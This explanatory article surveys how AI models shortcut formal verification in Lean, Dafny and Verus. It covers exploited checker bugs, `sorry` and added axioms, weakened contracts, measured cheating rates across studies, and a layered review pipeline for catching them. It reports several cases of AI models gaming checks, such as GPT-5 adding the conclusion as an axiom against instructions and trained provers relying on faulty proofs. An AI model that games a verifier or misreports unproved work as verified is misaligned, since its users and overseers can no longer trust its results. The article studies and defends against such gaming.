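The full sorting contract has two postconditions (weight 1) and, in this simplified example, four array accesses (weight 0.5). A program with everything proved except the multiset condition gets Ω = (1 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 1) / 1.5 = 0.67. If the model deletes the multiset line and verifies the rest, Ω is at most 1, and the penalty of 1 makes the score 0 or less. If it assumes the condition instead, the penalty is 3 and the score is −2 or less.

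Partial credit also largely solves the problem of groups in which every answer fails. On *DafnyBench* tasks that ask for both code and proof, the model trained with partial credit verified 93.5% of the held-out programs, up from 66.1% before training. Training with a pass-or-fail reward and otherwise identical settings reached 71.0%.

The penalties apply only to what the audit can detect, and Ma and colleagues compare each submission with the specification the task supplied. If that specification requires only a result of at least 0, then `result := 0` receives the maximum score of 3. Some *DafnyBench* contracts may well be too weak, since fewer than half of its programs passed the test for allowing exactly one output.

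### Exploits that nobody notices

Wang and colleagues found the loophole because the pass rate jumped. An exploit that works on only a few tasks might cause no visible jump, and training would go on rewarding it. GasStationManager, the pseudonymous developer of SafeVerify, raised this worry in *A more robust RL pipeline?* (2025) after the discovery of DeepSeek's faulty proofs, writing that the training gives models an incentive to break the proof checker.

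One proposal is to plant canaries, theorems known to be false, among the training tasks. If the checker accepts a proof of one, the checker has a fault. The same idea works for programs, since no program should verify against a contract that is impossible to meet. A canary can expose a verifier bug or an escape hatch that the harness missed, but it can't show that another task's contract is too weak.

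GasStationManager also warns that if developers discard every model that a canary catches, they may select for models that exploit the checker only on theorems that look true. In the same discussion, Jason Rute doubts that a language model would seriously try to prove a blatantly false statement, so the canaries would have to be plausible.

Rute also questions the premise that checkers will always have exploitable bugs. The code that everyone has to trust can be small and closely inspected, and other checkers can test it. Rute suggests a fast check during training, with slower, stricter checks occasionally and on all final results. Ammanamanchi and colleagues recommend using the strictest available verification in the training reward itself. That is safer, because by the time an occasional check finds an exploit, the model may already have learned it. But it takes more computing time, since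 training can require hundreds of thousands of checks. The kernel bugs found in the summer of 2026 suggest that Rute was too optimistic about how rare such bugs would be, though nobody has shown that a model found one through training.

Another language model could check the accepted proofs. When GasStationManager gave one of DeepSeek's faulty proofs to OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, both noticed, without access to Lean, that the `apply?` line did not finish the goal. But both also rejected a valid proof whose tactics they could not follow. A checker like this could flag proofs for closer inspection, but using its verdict as a reward would give the model being trained a second, less reliable checker to exploit.

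Developers can also test a verifier before they train on it. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026) studied a task small enough to calculate the correct reward exactly. A model had to identify which features of a request explained why an access policy allowed or blocked it. One flawed verifier checked only that the listed features were enough to determine the decision, so it did not penalize extra ones. During training, the model learned to list about eight features when three were enough. The flawed verifier's score reached 0.940, while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the exact reward instead raised the true score to 0.871.

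Before any training, the researchers gave this verifier pairs of good and bad explanations, and it preferred the worse one about a fifth of the time. Across their experiments, tests like this predicted the type of failure that followed, but not reliably its severity. A comparable test for Dafny tasks would be to check a few useless programs against every contract before training and remove any task whose contract accepts one.

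## How often generated proofs and programs use shortcuts

The 71% hack rate in *LongCat-Flash-Prover* came from a model trained against a loose checker. Most people who receive a "verified" result are using an ordinary model. For ordinary models, measured rates of shortcut use range from zero to 44%, largely because the studies count different things and divide by different totals.

### Proofs that developers published

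The lowest rate of shortcuts comes from proofs that developers chose to release. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 635 such proofs of competition problems from miniF2F. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 wrote 438 of them and Kimina-Prover-72B wrote 197; both models were trained to write Lean proofs. The audit listed each proof's axioms, using the same version of Mathlib as the prover's developers. It found no `sorry`, and the only nonstandard axioms were those that record trust in the compiler. Eleven proofs, all from Kimina, used `native_decide`, so a user who doesn't trust compiled code would reject 1.7% of all the proofs, or 5.6% of Kimina's.

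DeepSeek withdrew the miniF2F proof that relied on the `apply?` bug, so the 438 audited proofs are probably the corrected collection. The absence of `sorry` in them is therefore weak evidence about what the model originally wrote. The two faulty proofs in DeepSeek's appendix were for PutnamBench, which the audit did not cover.

The audit also looked at a third system, Goedel-Prover-V2. The files released as its miniF2F proofs were the problem statements with `sorry` in place of the proofs, so outsiders cannot check its score from that release.

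*ProofGate* also reports a 15.2% misalignment rate, the share of proofs where the Lean statement of the problem doesn't match the English one. The benchmark supplies the statements, so a mismatch is an error by whoever translated the problem, not cheating by the model that proved it. The figure covers only DeepSeek's proofs for the test half of miniF2F. The model solved about 217 of those problems, so 15.2% would be about 33.

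The score comes from SBERT, a neural network that turns a text into a list of numbers, or vector. Its developers trained it to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. The usual way to compare two vectors u and v is by the cosine of the angle between them:

similarity = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

This kind of score flags a pair of texts when their similarity falls below a chosen cut-off, but it is a poor test of logic. Changing "for every" to "for some" can make a theorem trivial, yet the similarity may hardly drop because nearly all the words stay the same. A Lean statement full of symbols may score low even if it is faithful, because it can look quite unlike the English.

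The audit's rate is within 1.2 percentage points of a rate that experts found by hand in earlier work. This is mildly reassuring about the total, but two methods could each flag 33 problems with none in common. The figure is a good reason to reread benchmark statements, but it doesn't justify rejecting any particular proof.

### The same family of models without a filter

Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, generated new proofs with three small provers on four benchmarks. They ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled. The smaller DeepSeek-Prover-V2, with 7 billion parameters, had a serious problem on PutnamBench:

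| Method | Attempts per problem | Apparently solved | Solved after the audit | Share removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 | 31% |
| Independent attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 | 44% |
| Tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 | 41% |
| Tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 | 43% |

All the removed proofs depended on `sorryAx`, although they had compiled and passed the usual scan for `sorry`. Screening found the same combination of `apply?` and `Cardinal` lemmas as in DeepSeek's faulty proofs.

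When attempts were independent, increasing them from 32 to 128 per problem raised the number of problems counted as solved from 13 to 18. Only one of the five additional solutions was genuine, so the pass rate alone would have overstated the improvement.

The tree search splits a problem into steps and spends more attempts on the branches where proofs compile, so it could favour branches that lead to the exploit. It found more false proofs than runs without it, but also more genuine ones, and at 128 attempts the share of proofs that were false was about the same. Vamshi and Yang do not attribute the false proofs to the search. Each PutnamBench figure comes from a single run.

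The four false proofs in the first row are 0.6% of the benchmark's 659 problems but 31% of the apparent solutions. For someone who has an accepted proof, 31% is the relevant figure.

The audit removed nothing from the results of the other two provers, Goedel-Prover-V2-8B and a 7-billion-parameter Kimina model, on any benchmark. It also removed nothing from DeepSeek's results on miniF2F or on two collections of physics problems. The rate therefore comes from one model on one benchmark, and it would be wrong to apply it to Lean provers in general.

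### When the model writes its own axioms

In these tests, somebody else had written the statement. Kim, Poiroux and Bosselut (2026), in *Do LLMs Game Formalization?*, had GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 write it themselves. They used 303 logic problems, each with premises and a conclusion in English. The model had to translate the premises into Lean axioms and the conclusion into a theorem, then prove the theorem or its negation. If it could do neither, it was supposed to answer "uncertain". Lean would not stop a model from adding the conclusion as another axiom.

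Kim and colleagues count a translation as gaming if its errors allow a proof that a faithful translation would not, whether or not the errors are deliberate.

They first let the models translate and prove in a single pass, under three conditions. In one, the model chose the answer. In another, the prompt named the answer to prove, and each problem ran twice, once for "true" and once for "false". The third added a hint that a literal translation might not be enough. The models produced code that compiled 87% to 99% of the time, and they rarely forced a proof:

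- When they could choose, 94% to 98% of their definite answers were correct.
- When the prompt named an answer, they reported failure in 40% to 76% of cases.
- In the 203 problems from one of the two datasets, each model proved both answers for 7 to 11 problems. Most of these turned out to be mistakes in the dataset. In seven problems the premises contradicted each other, so both proofs were valid but vacuous.

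Another model, Claude Opus 4.5, then classified 124 wrong answers and judged the translation unfaithful in 29. The hint seems to have made unfaithful translations more common, since they appeared in 17 of 49 wrong answers with it and 12 of 75 without it. Kim and colleagues conclude that there was no systematic gaming, which fits these numbers, but the judge missed some errors, such as DeepSeek-R1's translation of "a design by Max" as a design that Max adores.

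The second experiment divided the work into two stages. In the first, the model wrote the axioms and the theorem, with `sorry` in place of the proof. In the second, it received this file and was told to replace `sorry` with a proof without changing the axioms or the theorem. GPT-5 nevertheless added axioms in 107 of 909 runs (12%). DeepSeek-R1 added or changed an axiom in only two runs.

The judge classified 105 of GPT-5's additions. In 59, the new axiom was the conclusion itself. Another 12 contradicted the existing axioms, 17 stated common knowledge that the premises had left out, and 13 had no basis. The additions tended to come after failed attempts. On problems where GPT-5 added axioms in some runs but not others, the runs with additions averaged 2.06 attempts, compared with 1.31 for the runs without them.

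One problem shows how GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 differ. One premise is that the United States won the most medals in Tokyo, and the conclusion is that it won the most at the last summer Olympics, but no premise connects Tokyo with those Olympics. GPT-5 translated the premise faithfully, could not prove the theorem, and added the conclusion as an axiom. It still answered "uncertain", so it did not present the proof as a success. DeepSeek-R1 translated the premise as if it already referred to the Olympics, which made it identical to the conclusion. Its reasoning included the remark that this reading "would make the theorem trivial".

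Comparison with the first-stage file reveals GPT-5's additions but not DeepSeek-R1's translation error, which was already in that file. DeepSeek-R1's near-zero rate of changes is therefore not evidence that its proofs were more faithful.

The two-stage design probably raised GPT-5's rate of shortcuts. The first stage fixed the theorem before anyone knew whether it was provable, and the second stage could not change it. When a problem's correct answer is "uncertain", no valid proof exists, but the prompt still called for complete code with a proof.

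The rate in these results also depends on what is counted. GPT-5 added axioms in 12% of all runs, or about 14% of the runs that compiled, assuming every run with added axioms compiled. It added axioms in at least one of three runs for 88 problems, or 29% of the total.

### Rates for verified code

*VeruSAGE* (Yang, Neamtu and colleagues, 2025) measured how often models cheated on the Rust proof tasks in *VeruSAGE-Bench*. The prompt forbids cheating and tells the model to run a checker before finishing. Without the checker, Claude Sonnet 4 cheated on 14% of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 7% and GPT-5 on 2%. With the checker, every model's rate fell below 1.5%, and the remaining cases tended to occur when the model could not find a proof.

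These rates are shares of all tasks, including those the model failed. Sonnet 4 solved 64% of the tasks without cheating in the main experiment. If it had got a cheat past Verus on another 14%, cheats would have made up 14/78, or 18%, of its accepted results. GPT-5 solved 50%, so the same calculation gives 2/52, or about 4%. Both figures are rough because they combine separate runs. GPT-5 gave up after 3.7 minutes on average, compared with 9.2 for Sonnet 4, which may partly explain its lower rate.

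Some changes to a specification are improvements. In an unfinished part of one operating system, Sonnet 4.5 pointed out five lemmas that needed correcting, and human experts agreed about all five. According to one lemma, removing the first element of a sequence leaves no other copy of that element, which is false for the sequence 1, 1. An automatic count that treats every changed specification as cheating would include this correction.

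In *An Empirical Study of LLM-Generated Specifications for VeriFast* (Fan, Tran and colleagues, 2026), the models could edit both code and contracts. VeriFast is a verifier for C and other languages, designed for programs with complicated memory structures. The study gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o 303 C functions in three versions each. One version described what the function should do only in English, and the other two included a formal contract. The researchers compared all 2,727 outputs with the inputs by hand.

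The models changed the code's behaviour in 246 outputs (9.0%). In 143 of these, the edit only caused a compiler error, for example by including a header file that doesn't exist. These mistakes benefit nobody, so they should not count as shortcuts.

Contracts became weaker in 116 outputs (4%) and changed in some other way in 90 (3%). The model wrote a weaker contract in 114 of 909 outputs (12.5%) when it had only the English description, but in only 2 of 1,818 when it received a formal contract. Giving the model a formal contract seems to prevent nearly all such weakening, even without a rule against editing it.

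The contract figures are also less certain than those for code. The researchers measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when two people agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.73 for changes to code but only 0.38 for contracts, mainly because the English descriptions were ambiguous.

VeriFast accepted just 855 of the outputs, and Fan and colleagues do not report how many of those had changed code or contracts. Excluding compiler errors, at most 103 of the accepted programs (12%) could have had changed code, and the true number could be far lower.

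### Systems that report only their successes

Two evaluations of verified Dafny code automatically blocked cheating but did not report how many attempts they blocked. Bursuc and colleagues inserted the model's answers into a fixed template and searched them for known ways to bypass the verifier. They also prepared for a trick that no model tried, in which a model opens a comment in one part of its answer and closes it in another, turning the specification in between into a comment.

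They then inspected five random successes for each language and source, or roughly 120 programs in Dafny, Verus and Lean. They found many faulty specifications but no further cheating. If 2.5% of accepted programs had contained a shortcut, there would have been only about a 5% chance that a random sample of 120 contained none. The true rate is therefore probably below 2.5%, as long as the inspectors could recognise shortcuts. This limit is approximate because the sample gave small sources as much weight as large ones.

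In *AxDafny*, Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) used the newer models GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Their system verified 725 of the 782 *DafnyBench* programs and 56.4% of 250 new contest problems. It rejects any file that omits an original contract clause or contains a listed escape hatch, and a language model checks for other kinds of cheating.

Both systems tell the model why its answer was rejected and let it try again. A model could use `assume`, be rejected, and then write a proof without it, and the published success rate would be the same as if it had never used the shortcut. Counting these rejections would have taken little extra work and would have shown how often recent models try shortcuts.

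Breen and colleagues offer indirect evidence. They compiled the 127 easy and medium contest programs that Dafny had accepted and ran them on the original tests. 38 passed, and the other 89 all failed by exceeding the time or memory limit, not by giving a wrong answer. A program that exploits a weak contract by returning a constant would normally finish quickly and give wrong answers, so few of the accepted programs can have worked that way. However, the tests cannot distinguish a slow program from one that never ends, and the system's list of forbidden constructs does not include `decreases *`, which lets Dafny accept code without a proof that it terminates.

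### Comparing the figures

| Study | What it counted | Rate | Out of | Did the prompt forbid it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *ProofGate* | Proofs with `sorry` or an unexplained axiom | 0% | 635 published proofs | Unknown |
| Vamshi and Yang | DeepSeek proofs that depend on `sorryAx` | 31–44% | 13 to 44 apparent PutnamBench solutions | Unknown |
| Kim and colleagues, one pass | Unfaithful translations | 23% | 124 wrong answers | No |
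| Kim and colleagues, two stages | Axioms that GPT-5 added | 12% | 909 runs | Yes |
| *VeruSAGE*, no checker | Any cheating | 2–14% | All tasks | Yes |
| *VeruSAGE*, with checker | Any cheating | Under 1.5% | All tasks | Yes |
| Fan and colleagues | Changed code | 9% | 2,727 outputs, mostly unverified | No, edits allowed |
| Fan and colleagues | Weakened contracts | 4% | 2,727 outputs, mostly unverified | No, edits allowed |
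| Bursuc and colleagues | Cheating that the filter had missed | 0% | About 120 accepted programs | Unknown |

Only the second row is close to a hack rate in Tan's sense, because it gives confirmed shortcuts as a share of the results the checker accepted. The other figures can't be ranked against it or against each other.

### Why the rates differ

Filtering explains much of the gap between the first two rows. Developers who publish proofs have usually checked them, and outsiders also checked DeepSeek's. Results straight from a model have not been checked, so the rate for unfiltered proofs is the better guide to them.

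Shortcuts also depend on a problem's difficulty. DeepSeek's small model solved about three quarters of miniF2F honestly and did not need the exploit there, but it solved fewer than 2% of PutnamBench honestly with 128 independent attempts. The timing of the cheating in the GPT-5 and Rust experiments fits the same pattern. On the advanced algebra benchmark FATE, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 answered a hard problem with `sorry` and described this as "admittedly cheating" (*FATE*, 2025). Difficulty alone is not enough, however. The physics problems were also hard for the small DeepSeek model, but its few attempts at the exploit there failed to compile. Vamshi and Yang suspect that it lacked the subject knowledge to build the Lean code the exploit needs.

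The effect of a warning is harder to judge, because none of these studies ran the same model on the same tasks with and without one. Warnings are not enough on their own, since GPT-5 added axioms despite an explicit instruction not to. The Rust experiment gives better evidence about the effect of a checker that the model can run itself. The checker may have made the models cheat less overall, or it may have led them to undo only the cheats it detected. The count would miss any cheat the checker doesn't recognise, whether or not the models could run the checker.

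Every rate in the table has this limitation. Breen and colleagues' automatic comparison, as they describe it, checks that the original contract clauses are still present, so it would not detect a model adding `requires Sorted(a)` to the `Sort` method. Their scoring rules forbid this addition, and their reviewing model might detect it. An axiom audit likewise cannot detect when a valid proof establishes less than intended.

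*ProofVMM* (Mickus and Petkevičius, 2026) reports proofs that cover only special cases in a Lean project that aims to multiply large integers faster than the best known methods. Five of the project's ten parts had the status "Proved", with no gaps left. Three establish the full claim, but the other two prove it only for special cases with a fixed constant. In a separate session on one of the project's open targets, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash produced 21 supporting theorems that Lean's kernel accepted, but the target remained unproved.

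## Putting the checks together before accepting a result

A reviewer can run most of these checks on a small generated program in an afternoon. The order matters because some checks mean little until others have passed.

### The order of work

Before the model starts, someone should store a trusted copy of the statement where the model can't edit it. Once the result arrives, the reviewer works down this table:

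| Step | Dafny and Verus | Lean and Rocq |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Rebuild in a sandbox | Verify every file, with fixed versions and options | Build the whole project and confirm that the theorem exists |
| 2. Compare the task | Contracts, helper definitions, termination annotations, any fixed code | The theorem's type and every definition it uses |
| 3. List assumptions and opt-outs | `dafny audit` and a source search; in Verus, a source search | `#print axioms` or `Print Assumptions`, and a search for code the list omits |
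| 4. Recheck the proof | No stored proof to recheck | Replay, ideally with a second kernel |
| 5. Test the assumptions | `assert false` and a typical caller | A proof of `False` from the hypotheses, and a typical example |
| 6. Test the guarantee | Useless programs and corrupted outputs | The same |
| 7. Run the program | Known cases, under a time limit | The same |
| 8. Read | The contract, remaining assumptions and unverified code | The statement, its definitions, any extra axioms and unverified code |

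Fixed programs carry out the first four steps, usually within minutes for a small project, and give the same answer every time. Steps 5 to 7 need some thought about which examples to try. Reading takes a person's full attention, so it makes sense to save it for results that have passed every other check.

The order also prevents misunderstandings. Suppose the model has deleted the multiset line from the sorting contract. A reviewer who tests the contract first will find it too weak and may blame whoever wrote the task. Comparing the files first shows that the model changed the contract.

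The statement is arguably the first thing to check. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post about AI-generated proofs, makes this the first of its four questions. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, many with Lean code. For about 38 of the 290 theorems that came with code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's multiplicity conjecture, which had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is the paper's Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had never claimed that the file proved the conjecture.

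A quick look at the main theorem is enough to discover such a mismatch and can save a lot of computing. The post's author ran out of memory compiling Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem and had to borrow a machine with 96 cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. For a large project, it therefore makes sense to glance at the statement at the start and read it carefully at the end. The careful reading can be long. An AI system built by the company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups, and the statement alone depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions.

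When many candidates share one contract, as in a benchmark, a reviewer can test and read the contract once, before any model receives the task.

### A merge gate for Verus proofs

Strelbytska and colleagues built the early steps into their pipeline for Verus proofs. One model, the prover, works on a development branch of the project. A set of fixed scripts, the gatekeeper, decides what enters the main branch:

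1. The prover writes part of the proof and runs Verus for quick feedback.
2. It asks the gatekeeper to check that version. The scripts compare the task with the original, search for new escape hatches and return a full report.
3. It asks for a review. A second model, which starts with a fresh context, reads the new work and returns a verdict with a list of problems to fix.
4. It asks for a merge. The scripts allow this only if the latest version has passed both the checks and the review.

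The gatekeeper has its own account. It also signs every verdict and records it in a log that the prover can read but not change, so the prover can't record its own approval.

The scripts also refuse to merge a version that has ever received a rejection. Otherwise the prover could keep requesting reviews until it got an approval. If a reviewer wrongly approved a given bad proof 5% of the time, ten independent requests would have a 40% chance of getting it through. The rule seems to apply to each version separately, so a prover might still get another chance by making a trivial edit.

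The gate protects the Verus statement but can't establish that the statement is the right one. Strelbytska and colleagues have no formal guarantee that their translations from TLA+ are faithful.

### What a model reviewer adds

When a proof fails, Verus shows which condition it could not prove but gives no counterexample. A model reviewer can suggest what went wrong and how to fix it. In one run, the prover was going to write nearly the same argument about 15 times, and the reviewer told it to write a single general lemma instead. A shorter proof is also easier for people to maintain.

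The reviewer also examines the prover's claims that a property is false. The prover can use such a claim to avoid a hard proof, so Strelbytska and colleagues tell the reviewer to challenge these claims forcefully and retrace any counterexample itself. The reviewer caught the false disproof of Agreement this way.

A reviewer with these instructions may also dismiss a correct report. Strelbytska and colleagues acknowledge that their pipeline can't reliably distinguish a false statement from a true one that is too hard to prove. It would be safer to require machine-checkable evidence, such as a proof of the negation, much as *Vero* does for conflicting specifications.

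Model reviewers also miss errors. In the tests described earlier, Codex approved about a quarter of its own faulty specifications, and none of the model judges flagged the contradiction in the Fresnel theorem. A sensible rule lets a model reviewer reject a result that passed the fixed checks but not approve one that failed them.

*KAPPA* (Wang, 2026) applies a similar division of labour to statistics papers. Some agents translate a paper's results and proofs into Lean, and others review the work. They compare each statement with the paper before trying to prove it, and store a fingerprint to detect later changes. Wang tested the software on the uncorrected versions of three published papers that later received public corrections. It found the known error in each, at the step identified in the correction. When the same model worked directly with Lean, it classified fewer results correctly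 on the longest paper and reported some statements as proved when it had proved only narrower ones. The test was small, but the comparison suggests that the procedure contributed to the results, not just the model.

### Sound results that the checks reject

Strict checks reject some good work. Rute (2025) considers a few wrong rejections acceptable in a proof checker, but not wrong acceptances. That is reasonable when a model can try again, but less so when the checks would reject every honest solution.

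**Axioms.** A proof may depend on an important earlier result that nobody has yet verified in Lean. Rute (2025), in *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, would allow an axiom in this case but warns that every axiom makes a proof "twice as hard to trust". *KAPPA* has a useful intermediate verdict, "verified conditionally", which lists each unproved input as a named hypothesis so that the user can decide whether to believe it.

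**Helper lemmas and definitions.** *TAIL* (Vergo, 2025) presents a template for AI-generated Lean proofs with a strict mode that bans new definitions. Jason Rute objected that many proofs need new definitions, for example to construct a counterexample, and that a reviewer can skip any that the theorem's statement doesn't use. He also thought that the template's keyword bans would reject legitimate work and still let fake proofs through. Comparing statements and listing axioms avoids most of these problems.

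**Repaired specifications.** A model that corrects a faulty contract will fail the comparison, as it should. The harness can save the proposed change with the model's explanation and send both to the contract's owner. If the owner agrees, the corrected contract becomes the trusted copy and all the checks run again.

In Strelbytska and colleagues' tests on VerusBench, an older set of short tasks, 5% of the failed runs ended with a proof that Verus accepted but the comparison rejected because the model had edited the code or specification. On their own tasks the share was at most 1%. They don't report how many of the VerusBench edits were harmless, so these figures give only some idea of how often the comparison rejects a proof unnecessarily.

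A checker may also stop without accepting a proof or finding an error in it. When Sutherland checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, the versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean 4.36.0 gave no verdict because they did not support one of its datatypes. A newer con-leche accepted it. Another checker, lean4lean, reached its step limit on five of the 175,187 files and accepted all five once Sutherland raised the limit. A harness therefore needs a third outcome, "no verdict", so that it neither rejects such a proof nor counts it as checked.

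### Evidence to keep

Someone else should be able to repeat the checks later without relying on the reviewer or on a language model. Sutherland's page is a good example of what to store:

- the version of each tool
- the trusted statement file
- the axiom list and the file that produced it
- the settings file for Comparator
- hashes of the compiled files, which reveal any later change
- each checker's log, with its running time and exit code

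The page also offers the exported proof for download, so other people can check it without compiling anything, although the check needs about 100 gigabytes of memory. Dafny and Verus produce no such proof, so a reviewer should keep the complete source, the exact command with its options, the solver's version, the verifier's output and, for Dafny, the audit report.

The result of a check can depend on the tool's version. Strelbytska and colleagues used a single release of Verus because later ones reject every task in their collection at compile time, whatever the proof. Artificial Wasteland's *The Footprint Moved*, an audit of 26 Lean files by a small website, includes a one-line theorem that depends on two axioms under Lean 4.35.0 and three under 4.36.0. Nobody had changed the file, but Lean's library had replaced a lemma that the proof uses. Without a record of the version, the changed list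 of axioms might look like tampering.

### A worked tally

All the figures in this example are invented. Suppose a verifier accepts 1,000 candidates in a clean build, and the remaining checks go as follows:

| Check | Rejected | Left |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the task | 50 | 950 |
| List assumptions and opt-outs | 60 | 890 |
| Replay with a second kernel | 5 | 885 |
| Test the assumptions | 15 | 870 |
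| Test the guarantee | 120 | 750 |
| Run the program | 20 | 730 |
| Read the contract and unverified code | 30 | 700 |

After the first two checks, 890 strict successes remain, so the hack rate as Tan defines it is 11%. But later checks reject 190 of those 890, or 21%, mostly because the contract was too weak. If reading each result takes 20 minutes, doing it last saves 90 hours.

Suppose that 20 of the 300 rejected results were sound, and that 1% of the 700 accepted ones, or seven, are still wrong. The checks have rejected 20 of the 713 sound results, just under 3%. The model can try those again, but nobody knows which seven of the accepted results are wrong. A reviewer would have to examine about 300 randomly chosen accepted results closely, and find no errors, just to be 95% confident that the error rate is below 1%.

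An error rate of 1% may be fine for a single routine but not for a large library. If each part is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the chance that all n parts are right is

(1 − p)ⁿ

With p at 1%, the chance that every part is right is 37% for 100 parts and 0.7% for 500. For a 95% chance that all 500 are right, p would have to be about 1 in 10,000. In practice the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a model that finds a gap in the checks may use it repeatedly. For a given error rate, this makes an entirely sound library more likely, but it also means that a faulty library will tend to have many faults.

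In a library, an assumed proof does more damage than a weak contract. If the contract for `Sort` omits the multiset condition, a caller that needs the original elements can't complete its own proof, and somebody will probably notice. But if `Sort` has the full contract and the model assumed the result instead of proving it, every caller can rely on a false guarantee and still verify. Listing the assumptions again for the assembled library is therefore worthwhile.

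### Matching the effort to the stakes

A clean build, an axiom list and a careful reading of the statement are usually enough for a draft. Rares Buhai, a researcher in theoretical computer science, had done roughly this after using AI to formalize a theorem from a recent paper, and then asked the Lean forum what else could go wrong (*Vibe coding safety*, 2025). One person recommended checking the types in the statement, because in Lean 2 − 3 is 0 for natural numbers but −1 for integers. Others suggested avoiding `native_decide` and publishing the proof in a repository, which records the versions the proof needs.

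The Lean community's *Did you prove it?*, a guide for people who believe they have proved something, adds an easily forgotten check that the build includes the file with the main theorem. If no other file imports it, `lake build` can succeed without checking the proof. For a theorem that Mathlib does not already state, the guide also requires a Lean expert to confirm that the formal statement has the intended meaning.

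This last requirement deserves the most attention. In the discussion Rute started about standards, Boris Alexeev called wrong formal statements the biggest problem when nobody is trying to cheat. The website's audit fits this view. Six kernels accepted all 26 files, but 13 statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

A benchmark has to apply the same checks to every entry. On Lean's public leaderboard for AI systems, people review each new problem, and Comparator then verifies the solutions automatically. When Hatfield (2026) described a site that relies on 19 banned words and an axiom list, Johan Commelin replied that Comparator is the recommended way to verify AI-generated proofs. A benchmark should also publish how many attempts its checks rejected, which most of the evaluations in the previous section did not do.

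A training reward needs the strictest automatic checks that developers can practically run. People can't read hundreds of thousands of candidates, so they have to review the tasks before training starts.

For deployed software, the whole sequence of checks is worthwhile, as is ordinary testing of the code that no theorem covers. For Lean proofs, a second kernel is also worthwhile, but it is switched off in the sample settings in Comparator's documentation on Reservoir, Lean's package index. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) strongly recommends using several checkers, although Breitner has not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

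How much further a reviewer should go depends on who might be trying to deceive them. Timothy Chow, in the same discussion of standards, distinguishes a government with almost unlimited resources from a model that is merely good at finding subtle bugs, and advises stating which one the checks are meant to stop. A company verifying its own model's code mainly has to worry about shortcuts the model learned in training, while a site that pays strangers for proofs should expect people to attack the checker on purpose.
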